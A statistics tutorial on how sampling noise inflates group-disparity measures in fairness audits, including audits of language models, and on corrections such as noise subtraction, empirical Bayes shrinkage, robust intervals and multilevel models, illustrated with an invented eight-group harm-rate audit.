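The expected variance of the observed rates is the variance of the true rates plus the average squared standard error. In the audit of 20 equal groups, the true rates have zero variance and every standard error is 6.7 points, so the observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.

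Lum and colleagues find the same upward bias in every summary of group differences they examine. Here they are for the invented audit:

| Summary | Calculation | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Highest raw mean minus lowest | 30 points |
| Max-min ratio | Highest raw mean divided by lowest | Undefined (30% / 0%) |
| Maximum absolute difference | Largest distance from the groups' average | 18.1 points |
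| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the groups' average | 7.3 points |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances, divided by $K-1$ | 90 squared points (standard deviation 9.5) |
| Generalized entropy index | A measure of income inequality, here with its parameter set to 2 | 0.28 |

Popular software uses several of these measures. Microsoft's Fairlearn compares the highest and lowest groups, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use the entropy index.

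The mean absolute deviation is biased upward because it ignores signs. If a group's true rate equals the average, its raw mean will be too high in some samples and too low in others. These errors cancel across samples, but their absolute values don't, so errors in both directions add to the measured disparity.

The bias also makes comparisons between attributes unfair. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. As the number of groups rose and each group shrank, every summary measure overstated the true differences more. An evaluator who splits the same prompts into 15 age bands, and separately into 40 languages, could conclude that the model discriminates more by language than by age, even if the true differences are equally large.

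### Subtracting the noise

Since the bias in the variance has a known size, the evaluator can subtract it:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\; V - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat s_k^2\right)$$

Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to William Cochran's 1954 work on combining experiments. The estimator includes a maximum with zero because the subtraction can give a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. Cutting it off at zero brings back a little upward bias when the true spread is small.

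In the invented audit, the raw means have a variance of 90.0 squared percentage points. If every group's standard error is calculated from the overall rate of 10.5%, as in the first table, the average squared standard error is 40.9, so noise alone would be expected to produce nearly half of the observed variance. Subtracting that part leaves 49.2, which lowers the estimated standard deviation between groups from 9.5 points to about 7.0.

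The corrected figure isn't precise. Using each group's own raw mean for its standard error gives 6.8 points instead, even though this counts H's standard error as zero. Leaving out G's ten prompts would change the corrected spread much more, to only about 3 points, because the formula gives G as much weight as A. If all eight true rates were equal, chance would still produce an observed standard deviation of 9.5 points or more roughly one time in twenty.

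The formula also assumes that the groups' samples are independent. If every group receives the same prompts with only the group's name changed, an unusually provocative prompt tends to raise all the raw means together. Such shared errors don't widen the gaps between groups, so subtracting the full squared standard errors overcorrects for noise.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap breaks the correction

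Bootstrapping an interval for the spread fails badly, even when the correction is applied to each resample. The observed raw means already contain one round of sampling noise, resampling from them adds a second, and the correction removes only one of the two.

The size of the second round follows from the same kind of algebra. Over both steps, the variance of a resampled raw mean $\hat p_k^*$ is

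$$\underbrace{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}_{\text{original sample}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}\left(1-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)}_{\text{resampling}}$$

which is almost twice the usual amount. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues therefore subtracts, for each resample, the average across groups of

$$\frac{\hat p_k^*(1-\hat p_k^*)}{n_k}\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)$$

The test used 100 groups with 5,000 people in all. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and the model's accuracy was either 80% for every group or spread evenly across groups from 10% to 90%. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated datasets in which a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

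| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated every group equally, the uncorrected intervals never included a variance of zero. The double correction works well here, but these audits have far more groups than most. The correction also subtracts slightly too little for very small groups, because $\hat p^*(1-\hat p^*)$ underestimates $p(1-p)$ on average, by about a fifth with ten prompts.

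Lum and colleagues then applied the method to Adult Income, a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a classifier to predict who earns over $50,000 and compared its performance across five racial groups and eight age bands. The oldest band held only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The true positive rate (the share of high earners whom the classifier correctly identifies) is estimated from even fewer people, because only the high earners in each group count. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of this rate excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have reported a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The small groups contain too few people to show whether the classifier is fair to them.

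### The same mistake in audits of language models

A disparity should be compared with random variation, but both have to be measured in the same way. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical job, loan and medical profiles under names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs on an unchanged profile. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But six random draws have a wider range than two. If the noise is normally distributed, the range is 2.25 times as wide on average, which accounts for nearly all of their result.

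The mismatched comparison made 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt style appear to show more disparity than noise. When each six-name range was compared with a six-run range, the count fell to 10, and in those the model's answers varied so little between runs that there was hardly any noise to compare with. A separate test, which looked for the same ordering of groups across many profiles, found small differences in four hiring combinations. In all four, names suggesting white men scored lowest, with a gap of 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 between the highest and lowest groups. Comparing ranges can therefore miss small, real differences as well as suggest false ones.

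Flip rates have a similar problem. A flip rate is how often a model's decision changes when only the person's demographic description changes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, reran a medical agent on unchanged cases and found that its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If the model chooses an action with probability $p_0$ for one description and $p_1$ for the other, the expected flip rate is

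$$p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1) + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

Like the variance, the expected flip rate is noise plus a squared effect, here the squared difference between the two probabilities. If a new description raises the probability from 10% to 20%, the expected flip rate is 26%, and only one percentage point of that comes from the squared difference. So a high flip rate may be mostly noise, and a flip rate no higher than noise alone would produce isn't evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the changes instead.

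Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared 400 pairs of explanations for cases that differed only in the person's demographic details. All eight measures, including length and tone, showed "statistically significant disparities," with p-values below $10^{-62}$. But the test was only of whether the absolute difference within a pair was typically above zero. Absolute differences can't be negative, so almost any change in wording will produce a significant result. Swapping one name for another from the *same* group would probably produce one too, so the differences between groups should have been compared with the differences from that kind of swap. Veldanda also reports signed differences between groups, which are more informative about who gets the worse explanations.

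Other studies compare the spread between groups under different conditions. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender, usually with 100 responses per prompt. They counted each group's "marked words," which appear significantly more often for that group than for a reference group such as white people or men. The standard deviation of these counts across the 15 groups was significantly lower in all five models when the prompt gave a surname and title ("Ms. Garcia") instead of a description ("a Hispanic woman"), and also when the prompt took the form of an interview. They concluded that these prompts reduce disparities between groups.

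The study doesn't correct these standard deviations for noise. If noise were the same under every type of prompt, it would inflate all of them without changing which was largest. But noise was probably lower with names, because names also greatly reduced the average number of marked words, and counts usually vary less when they are lower. For bios by Llama-3.3-70B, the study's regression implies a fall from about 18 marked words per group to about 3. If the counts varied like Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean, the standard deviation due to noise alone would fall from 4.2 to 1.8. This fall of 2.4 is less than half of the 5.9-point reduction the study reports for names in this model, so such noise probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, marked words aren't independent events, and their true noise could be larger.

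The study discarded responses in which the model refused or answered as an AI, and for Gemma-3-27B this removed every interview response for some groups and prompts. With fewer responses, fewer words can reach statistical significance, so the count of significant words can fall even if stereotyping doesn't. This also makes Gemma's interview result less reliable than the results for Llama-3.3-70B and the two OLMo models, which lost at most 2.4% of their responses.

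Marked words have no simple standard-error formula, but an evaluator could estimate the noise by running every prompt twice with different random seeds. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the sampling variance of a single run, which the evaluator can then subtract from the variance between groups.

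## Empirical Bayes: pulling noisy rates towards a common value

Subtracting the noise corrects the estimated spread but doesn't change any group's raw mean. G's is still 30% and H's is still zero. Empirical Bayes uses the same noise estimate to adjust the rates. If chance has spread the raw means too far apart, moving them closer together should bring them nearer to the true rates on average.

Supporters of this approach want to keep the total error small across the many estimates in an audit table. By that standard, estimating G's rate from its ten prompts alone wastes information, because the other 455 prompts show what harm rates this model usually has, and 30% would be unusual.

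### The James–Stein result

Suppose the raw means of $K$ groups all have the same standard error $s$. Before looking at the data, the evaluator picks a central value $m$, then multiplies each raw mean's distance from $m$ by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1. The expected total squared error is

$$c^2 K s^2 + (1-c)^2 D, \quad \text{where } D = \sum_k (p_k - m)^2$$

The left-hand term is variance and the right-hand term is squared bias. Reporting the raw means corresponds to $c = 1$. Lowering $c$ to 0.99 cuts the variance by about 2% and adds only a ten-thousandth of $D$ in squared bias. So a small enough amount of shrinkage reduces the total error whatever the true rates are. The best factor is

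$$c = \frac{D}{D + Ks^2} = 1 - \frac{Ks^2}{D + Ks^2}$$

The evaluator doesn't know $D$. But the raw means' own squared distances from $m$ add up to a number, $S$, whose expected value is exactly $D + Ks^2$. The James–Stein estimator uses $S$ instead, and replaces $K$ with $K-2$ to allow for the fact that $S$ is itself noisy:

$$m + \left(1 - \frac{(K-2)s^2}{S}\right)(\hat p_k - m)$$

*Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) proved that this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw means for every possible set of true values. The proof requires at least three groups and independent, normally distributed estimates with equal, known variances. With only one or two groups, any estimator that has a lower expected total than the raw means for some true values has a higher one for others. If $m$ equals every true value, the expected total falls from $Ks^2$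 to $2s^2$. If $m$ is far from all of them, $S$ is large and the estimates stay close to the raw means, so the expected total is only slightly below $Ks^2$.

James and Stein also stated a version of their theorem that doesn't assume normality, but they had no explicit formula for it that they could "seriously recommend." Raw harm rates in small groups are far from normal, so the version that assumes normality applies to them only approximately.

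### Eighteen baseball players

Many statisticians doubted that this would matter in practice. John Tukey said in 1972 that the improvement would not exceed ten percent. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the estimator on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of his attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season.

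They shrank the averages towards the mean of all 18 instead of a value chosen in advance. This changes $K-2$ to $K-3$, so there must be at least four groups. They also transformed the averages to give them nearly equal variances, as the theorem requires.

The estimator kept only 21% of each player's distance from the mean. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, in units where the noise in one player's average has a variance of 1. The shrunken estimate was more accurate than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players.

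One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, who started the season at .400. The estimator predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris had included him because he was an exceptional hitter in earlier seasons. The estimator doesn't use that knowledge because it relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that before seeing the data, nothing distinguishes one player's expected average from another's. An evaluator who already has good reason to think that models treat a certain group worse shouldn't assume that group is exchangeable with the rest.

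The theorem covers only the total squared error. With 18 players, the expected squared error for a single player can be up to 4.6 times that of the raw average. Efron and Morris therefore tried capping how far an estimate may move from its raw value. One cap lowered this worst case to 1.52 times while keeping 80% of the expected reduction in total error, and it raised Clemente's estimate to .351. But it also increased the largest error in the data, for Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316.

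### Groups of different sizes

Every player had 45 attempts, but the groups in the invented audit have between 10 and 200 prompts. The James–Stein estimator would move every group's raw mean the same fraction of the way to the centre, which makes little sense when some means are far more precise than others. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, advises against using it when variances are unequal, as they are in almost every application.

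Robert Fay and Roger Herriot faced this problem at the US Census Bureau in the 1970s. As Morris recounts, a federal programme that shared revenue with local governments needed income figures every year for small places, including about 15,000 with fewer than 500 people. The 1970 census had collected income data from only a 20% sample, so the figures for such places were very noisy. Fay and Herriot used a regression to predict each place's income from its housing values and tax data. They then averaged the prediction with the place's own sample estimate, giving the sample estimate more weight where it was more precise. Their method became a standard tool of *small-area estimation*, the branch of statistics that deals with places too small for reliable survey results.

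To derive the weights, let $m$ be the predicted value for a group. In the simplest case it is the same for every group. The true rates vary around $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and group $k$'s raw mean varies around its true rate with standard error $s_k$. If the estimate is $m + w(\hat p_k - m)$, its expected squared error is

$$w^2 s_k^2 + (1-w)^2\tau^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w s_k^2 = (1-w)\tau^2$, and so

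$$w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_k^2}$$

This is the weight on the group's own rate, and the rest goes on the prediction. The two weights are equal when the group's standard error equals the between-group spread. As the number of prompts grows, $s_k$ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the raw mean.

Nothing so far requires normal distributions. If the true rates and the sampling errors are both normal, Bayes' rule leads to the same weights. The probability density of the true rate $p_k$, given the raw mean, is proportional to

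$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat p_k - p_k)^2}{2s_k^2} - \frac{(p_k - m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

Collecting the terms in $p_k$ gives a normal distribution whose mean weights each source by one over its variance:

$$\text{E}[p_k \mid \hat p_k] = \frac{\hat p_k/s_k^2 + m/\tau^2}{1/s_k^2 + 1/\tau^2} = w_k \hat p_k + (1-w_k)m$$

Its variance is $w_k s_k^2$, which is always smaller than the raw mean's variance, $s_k^2$. Statisticians call this the *normal-normal* model. The method is "empirical" because the evaluator estimates $m$ and $\tau$ from the same data, then treats them as known.

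### Shrinking the invented audit

The previous section's estimate of $\tau$ counted every group equally. A weighted version gives more influence to the groups with precise rates. Let $a_k = 1/s_k^2$, let $\bar p$ be the average of the raw means weighted by $a_k$, and let

$$Q = \sum_k a_k(\hat p_k - \bar p)^2$$

If all the true rates were equal, $Q$ would be $K-1$ on average. Real differences add $\tau^2$ times a known constant, so the estimate is

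$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{Q - (K-1)}{\sum_k a_k - \sum_k a_k^2/\sum_k a_k}\right)$$

As before, the standard errors come from the pooled rate of 10.5%, so $s_k^2 = 0.105 \times 0.895/n_k$. If we used H's own raw mean instead, its standard error would be zero, and H would keep its perfect score while every other group moved towards the common value.

In the invented audit, $Q$ is 10.6, against an expected 7 if all groups were alike. This gives a $\tau$ of about 3.2 percentage points. The central value, which weights each raw mean by $1/(\hat\tau^2 + s_k^2)$, is 11.0%. The table also shows the results with the unweighted estimate of $\tau$, which is 7.0 points and gives a central value of 11.4%.

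| Group | Prompts | Raw mean | Weight on raw mean (τ = 3.2) | Estimate (τ = 3.2) | Weight on raw mean (τ = 7.0) | Estimate (τ = 7.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10.0% | 68% | 10.3% | 91% | 10.1% |
| B | 100 | 8.0% | 51% | 9.4% | 84% | 8.5% |
| C | 60 | 15.0% | 39% | 12.5% | 76% | 14.1% |
| D | 40 | 7.5% | 30% | 9.9% | 68% | 8.8% |
| E | 25 | 20.0% | 21% | 12.8% | 57% | 16.3% |
| F | 20 | 5.0% | 17% | 9.9% | 51% | 8.1% |
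| G | 10 | 30.0% | 10% | 12.8% | 34% | 17.8% |
| H | 10 | 0.0% | 10% | 9.9% | 34% | 7.5% |

With the smaller $\tau$, G falls from 30% to 12.8% and H rises from zero to 9.9%. E passes G as the worst group by less than a tenth of a point, because E's 25 prompts give its raw mean about twice as much weight as G's. B now has the lowest estimate, although three other groups have lower raw means. The estimates span 3.4 points, compared with 30 points for the raw means.

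Because $s_k^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, the weight on a group's own rate is $n_k/(n_k + 95)$. This is equivalent to adding 95 imaginary prompts with a harm rate of 11.0% to every group. G has only ten real prompts, so its own rate gets a weight of about 0.095. With a $\tau$ of 7.0 points, the number of imaginary prompts falls to 19.

Efron and Morris saw similar reversals in a medical survey of 36 cities in El Salvador. For each city, they compared the number of people who tested positive for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, with the number expected from its age distribution. The city with the highest raw figure was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and its estimate fell to 3.5%. The second-highest city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate was still 19%.

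### Eight groups are too few to estimate the spread

The two estimates of $\tau$ use the same 465 prompts and the same model, but one gives 12.8% for G and the other gives 17.8%. They differ because the weighted estimate relies mostly on the large groups, whose raw means are fairly close together.

We can't tell from these data which is better. If all eight groups had the same true rate, chance would produce a $Q$ of 10.6 or more about one time in six, so a $\tau$ of zero is plausible, and it would make every group's estimate equal to the overall rate. But a standard 95% interval for $\tau$ extends to about 17 points, and at that value G would keep most of its distance from the centre. Eight groups provide only eight observations of how much groups vary, and most of these are very noisy. More prompts per group would make each observation more precise but would not add observations.

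A single verdict can also change every group's estimate. If the judge had marked one of G's three harmful outputs as harmless, the weighted estimate of $\tau$ would have fallen from 3.2 points to 1.3. The weight on A's own rate would have dropped from 68% to 28%, even though the results for A's 200 prompts were the same.

Errors in $\tau$ don't cancel out either. They make the shrinkage too strong on average, because the fraction by which an estimate moves towards the centre, $s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, is a curved function of $\tau^2$. Morris corrects for this by multiplying the fraction by $(K-r-2)/(K-r)$, where $r$ is the number of values estimated for the centre. With $K=8$ groups and one central value, the factor is 5/7. He derives it for groups with equal variances, so it is only a rough guide here, but applying it to the smaller $\tau$ would raise G's estimate from 12.8% to 17.7%. With a hundred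 groups, the factor would be 0.98 and would hardly change the estimates.

Even with 36 groups, $\tau$ can remain quite uncertain. For the cities in El Salvador, Efron and Morris treat values of $\tau^2$ from 0.0040 to 0.0372 as likely, which puts $\tau$ between about 6 and 19 points. One remedy is to average the group estimates over all plausible values of $\tau$, as a full Bayesian analysis does.

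### Shrinking counts directly

The normal-normal model is a rough approximation for 3 harmful outputs out of 10. The *beta-binomial* model works with the counts themselves. It assumes that the true rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which lies between 0 and 1 and can be lopsided. After $x$ harmful outputs in $n$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\frac{x + a}{n + a + b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are explicit counts of the harmful and harmless imaginary prompts. Matching the distribution to a mean of 11.0% and a standard deviation of 3.2 points gives $a \approx 10.6$ and $b \approx 86.5$, and G's estimate is 12.7%. This is close to the previous estimate, so the choice of distribution matters much less here than the value of $\tau$.

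The Beta distribution is also a cautious choice. Morris shows that, among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the best achievable squared error is largest for the Beta. If the true rates follow another distribution with the same mean and variance, the beta-binomial estimate will do no worse than the evaluator expected.

### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested empirical Bayes on a similar problem, estimating a language model's accuracy on each topic in a benchmark. They used four small open models and a dozen multiple-choice datasets, each containing between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. They drew a small sample from each dataset, estimated the accuracy for every subgroup, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000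 times.

Like Fay and Herriot, they shrank each subgroup's raw accuracy towards a regression prediction. The regression used numerical representations of the questions' text, the models' confidence in their answers, and indicators for the model and the task. On average, the mean squared error of the empirical Bayes estimates was about 30% lower than that of the raw accuracies and 20% lower than that of the regression predictions. The regression tended to be better than the raw accuracies for subgroups of up to 15 questions, and often worse for larger ones. Empirical Bayes had an error close to that of whichever was better.

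When every subgroup had the same number of questions, the typical gain over the raw means was more modest, and the regression became a poor substitute for data:

| Questions per subgroup | Regression error relative to raw means | Empirical Bayes error relative to raw means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The main exception was a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. The subgroups in this set were mostly large, so the raw means were accurate, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The regression's typical error was 14 points. Empirical Bayes gave the regression little weight, but the resulting estimates still had a typical error of about 4 points, slightly worse than the raw means.

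The regression also learned little about topics. Removing the text features hardly affected its accuracy, while removing the model indicators and confidence scores reduced it the most. Its predictions differed between models but were similar across tasks for the same model. Most of the benefit therefore came from pulling each topic's estimate towards the model's overall accuracy, much as the invented audit pulls each group's rate towards 11%. This works when a model performs about equally well on most topics, and auditors have to check each time whether harm rates are as similar across groups.

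Fogliato and colleagues' experiments with tabular data about people are closer to a fairness audit. They divided people by attributes such as race, age and sex and estimated a classifier's performance for each combination. Empirical Bayes matched or beat both the raw means and the regression alone on six of eight prediction tasks. On the other two, which had fewer than ten subgroups each, the regression alone did better, but empirical Bayes was still more accurate than the raw means. The researchers suggest that fewer than ten subgroups may be too few to fit the regression and estimate the spread well.

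The advantage of empirical Bayes over other ways of sharing information across groups is less certain. Herlihy and colleagues report that their structured regression, which builds shrinkage into the regression, can be more accurate than both James–Stein and empirical Bayes. Fogliato and colleagues found that empirical Bayes did better than structured regression on almost all of their datasets, but the difference was small enough that they recommend whichever is easier to implement.

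### Why the obvious interval is too narrow

The normal-normal model gives each estimate an interval of $\pm 1.96\sqrt{w_k}\,s_k$. With a $\tau$ of 3.2 points, G's interval is 6.9% to 18.6%, so ten prompts seem to be enough to estimate its harm rate to within six points. G's Wilson interval, which uses only G's own data, is 10.8% to 60.3%.

Most of that precision comes from assumptions. The interval treats $\tau$ as known, but if $\tau$ were 7.0 points, the interval would run from 6.6% to 28.9%. With eight groups, the estimate of $\tau$ can easily be zero, and every interval would then have zero width.

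It also assumes that the true rates follow a normal distribution. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that if this is wrong, a nominal 95% interval may contain the true value only 74% of the time, even when $\tau$ is correct. If a group has so few prompts that its own data have almost no weight, its interval is $m \pm 1.96\tau$. A distribution with standard deviation $\tau$ can have up to $1/1.96^2$, or 26%, of its values at least that far from the mean. This happens if about three quarters of the groups have exactly the central rate and the rest lie just outside the interval. In an audit, that would mean the model treats most groups alike and a minority quite differently, which is the sort of pattern evaluators are looking for.

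Coverage falls short by less when a group's own data get more weight. As a rule of thumb, Armstrong and colleagues say the shortfall is under five percentage points if the weight on the raw mean is at least 0.3. Only A, B and C meet this threshold with the smaller $\tau$, and D just misses it, but all eight groups meet it with the larger $\tau$. Because the result depends on $\tau$, the evaluator can't be sure which intervals to distrust.

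Their *robust* interval is wider but keeps the same shrunken estimate. That estimate has a standard error of $w_k s_k$ and a bias of $(1-w_k)(m - p_k)$. The evaluator can't know the bias for any one group, but $\tau$ determines its average square across groups. The method makes the interval wide enough to miss the true rate at most 5% of the time, whichever distribution with that average square the biases follow. For G, taking $\tau$ as 3.2 points, the interval grows from 6.9–18.6% to about 2–24%. Armstrong and colleagues usually also estimate how heavy the distribution's tails are, which rules out the most extreme distributions and shortens the intervals.

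In their simulations, average coverage fell as low as 78% for the naive interval. For the robust interval, it stayed at about 92% or more with normal data, but fell to 88% when the data were skewed and each group had only ten observations, as G and H do. All of these simulations had at least 100 groups. The method's guarantee holds only as the number of groups becomes large, because the method relies on good estimates of $\tau$ and the tails.

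Fogliato and colleagues used these robust intervals in their benchmark study. The intervals were about 20% narrower than those for the raw means, and most had coverage of at least 90%.

The 95% is an average across groups, so the interval may nearly always contain the true rate for typical groups but do so much less often for unusual ones, and least often for those whose true rates are furthest from their predictions. If an evaluator worries that this will affect women more than men, adding gender to the regression ensures that the average coverage is right for each. But no shrinkage interval can be much shorter than the ordinary one and still have 95% coverage for every group. Someone who wants to know about G specifically should therefore look at G's ordinary interval too.

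### When sample size predicts the harm rate

Ordinary shrinkage also assumes that a group's sample size is unrelated to its true rate. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) uses the Opportunity Atlas as its main example. The Atlas estimates how well children from poor families in each US neighbourhood do as adults. Neighbourhoods with few poor children have noisier estimates but also tend to be better places for a poor child to grow up. Ordinary shrinkage moves their estimates furthest, towards a national average that is too low for them. For a few of the outcomes Chen studied, selecting neighbourhoods by their shrunken estimates led to worse choices than using the raw ones.

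The same could happen in an audit. A group that rarely appears in prompts may also be rare in the model's training data, and the model may treat it worse for that reason. Pulling the small groups' rates towards a centre determined mostly by the large groups would then hide a real pattern. Or the evaluators may have written extra prompts for the groups they were already worried about, in which case the large groups would have the higher rates.

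Chen lets both the centre and the spread depend on the standard error:

$$m(s_k) + \frac{\tau^2(s_k)}{\tau^2(s_k) + s_k^2}\,\bigl(\hat p_k - m(s_k)\bigr)$$

A flexible regression of the raw estimates on their standard errors gives $m(s)$. Regressing the squared distances from $m(s)$ on the standard errors in a similar way, then subtracting $s^2$, gives $\tau^2(s)$. Chen's preferred version also estimates the shape of the distribution instead of assuming it is normal. In simulations based on 15 outcomes from the Atlas, this version achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in mean squared error for every outcome. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average, and only 40% for some outcomes.

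Calculating each group's standard error from its own raw harm rate would create a false link between the standard errors and the harm rates, even if all groups were the same size. Using the pooled rate instead avoids this false link, but it doesn't remove any real link between sample size and harm.

In the invented audit, the four smallest groups had 9 harmful outputs in 65 prompts, or 13.8%, and the four largest had 40 in 400, or 10.0%. The difference of 3.8 points has a standard error of 4.1, so it may well be due to chance. But if the evaluator used 13.8% as the centre for the small groups and kept $\tau$ at 3.2 points, G's estimate would rise from 12.8% to 15.4%, and H's from 9.9% to 12.5%. Chen could estimate the relationship from thousands of neighbourhoods, but an evaluator with eight groups has to choose the centre largely by judgement.

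## Multilevel models that share information between related groups

Ordinary empirical Bayes pulls every group's estimate towards the same centre using only the groups' counts, even though evaluators usually also know which attributes each group has. If a model treats older people badly, that is some evidence about how it treats older Black women, even without any prompts about them. Supporters of multilevel models think the estimate for such a group should use data on older people, Black people and women before it uses data on everyone.

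*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) makes this case with a hypothetical heart-disease model. A representative US sample of a few thousand people would include only a few dozen African American men aged 39 to 52. The evaluator could learn more about that group from data on white men of the same age and on slightly younger African American men than from the sample as a whole.

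Suppose the eight groups in the invented audit are the combinations of age (older or younger), race (Black or white) and gender (woman or man). The model produced harmful outputs for 17 of 105 prompts about older people (16.2%) and 32 of 360 about younger people (8.9%), a gap of about two standard errors. Race (12.6% for Black people, 10.0% for white people) and gender (11.0% for women, 10.2% for men) seem to matter much less.

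Group H, older white men, had no harmful outputs in ten prompts. Ordinary shrinkage estimates a below-average rate for H. But the other three older groups have raw means above the overall rate, so H's ten harmless outputs may just be luck.

### An effect for each attribute and each combination

A logistic multilevel model works with the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that no combination of effects can push a rate below 0% or above 100%. For group $g$, the model is

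$$\ln\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} = \beta_0 + a_{\text{age}(g)} + b_{\text{race}(g)} + c_{\text{gender}(g)} + u_g$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting level shared by all groups, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the effects of the group's age, race and gender. The combination effect, $u_g$, is specific to group $g$. Each kind of effect comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation ($\tau_{\text{age}}$, $\tau_{\text{race}}$, $\tau_{\text{gender}}$ or $\tau_{\text{comb}}$). The number of harmful outputs in $n_g$ prompts follows a binomial distribution with rate $p_g$.

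Setting $\tau_{\text{age}}$ to zero removes age from the model, so the estimate for older Black women draws as much on data from younger groups as from older ones. With a large $\tau_{\text{age}}$, the data alone determine the gap between older and younger people. A $\tau$ of 0.5 is already quite large on the log-odds scale, since one standard deviation either side of a 10.5% rate covers 6.6% to 16.2%.

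The most important setting is $\tau_{\text{comb}}$. If it is zero, the three attributes completely determine each group's rate, so the estimate for older Black women cannot differ from the rate their attributes imply, however much data there is about them. If it is very large, every group keeps its raw mean. If the three attribute spreads are all zero, only the combination effects remain, and the model becomes the ordinary shrinkage described in the previous section.

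A model with no combination effects can stay wrong however much data it is fitted to. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a preregistered comparison of estimators on survey data, found that a regression on age and sex barely improved as the sample grew, and attributed this to the regression being misspecified.

The table below applies the model to the invented audit. To keep the algebra simple, it adds the effects to the rates instead of the log-odds. It assumes a $\tau$ of 5 points for each attribute and 2.5 points for the combinations. These values imply an overall spread of 7.0 points across the eight groups, the same as the larger estimate used earlier. The differences from ordinary shrinkage therefore come from the model's structure.

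| Group | People described | Raw mean | Ordinary shrinkage | Prediction from attributes | Multilevel estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Younger white men | 10.0% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| B | Younger white women | 8.0% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| C | Older white women | 15.0% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| D | Younger Black women | 7.5% | 8.8% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| E | Older Black men | 20.0% | 16.3% | 15.9% | 16.4% |
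| F | Younger Black men | 5.0% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| G | Older Black women | 30.0% | 17.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% |
| H | Older white men | 0.0% | 7.5% | 14.2% | 13.3% |

G hardly changes, but H rises from 7.5%, the lowest estimate, to 13.3%, which is above average. If the audit had contained no prompts about older white men, the model would still have produced an estimate for them. Their combination effect would have stayed at zero, and the attributes alone would have predicted 16.6%. The interval around that prediction is wide, roughly 7% to 26%, because it includes uncertainty about both the attribute effects and the missing combination effect.

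For group H, 13.3% is a better estimate than 7.5% if age affects white men roughly as it affects everyone else. If this model treats older white men unusually well, the multilevel structure has pulled their estimate in the wrong direction, and ten prompts are too few to tell which is true.

### Averaging over tau instead of guessing it

The values of $\tau$ in that table were assumptions, because eight groups are too few to estimate them reliably. Estimates of even the single $\tau$ in ordinary shrinkage vary widely. The two earlier estimates were 3.2 and 7.0 points, and restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method in multilevel software, gives zero.

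A full Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for $\tau$, updates it with the data, and averages each group's estimate over the values that remain plausible, rather than choosing one value. In this audit, a $\tau$ of 7 points is about a third as likely as zero on the data alone, so the average still includes it, but with less weight.

The evaluator now has to choose the prior. The choice makes little difference when there are many groups, but Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) warn in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* that with few groups the result may closely resemble the prior. They write about meta-analysis, where the groups are medical studies, but they use the same normal-normal model.

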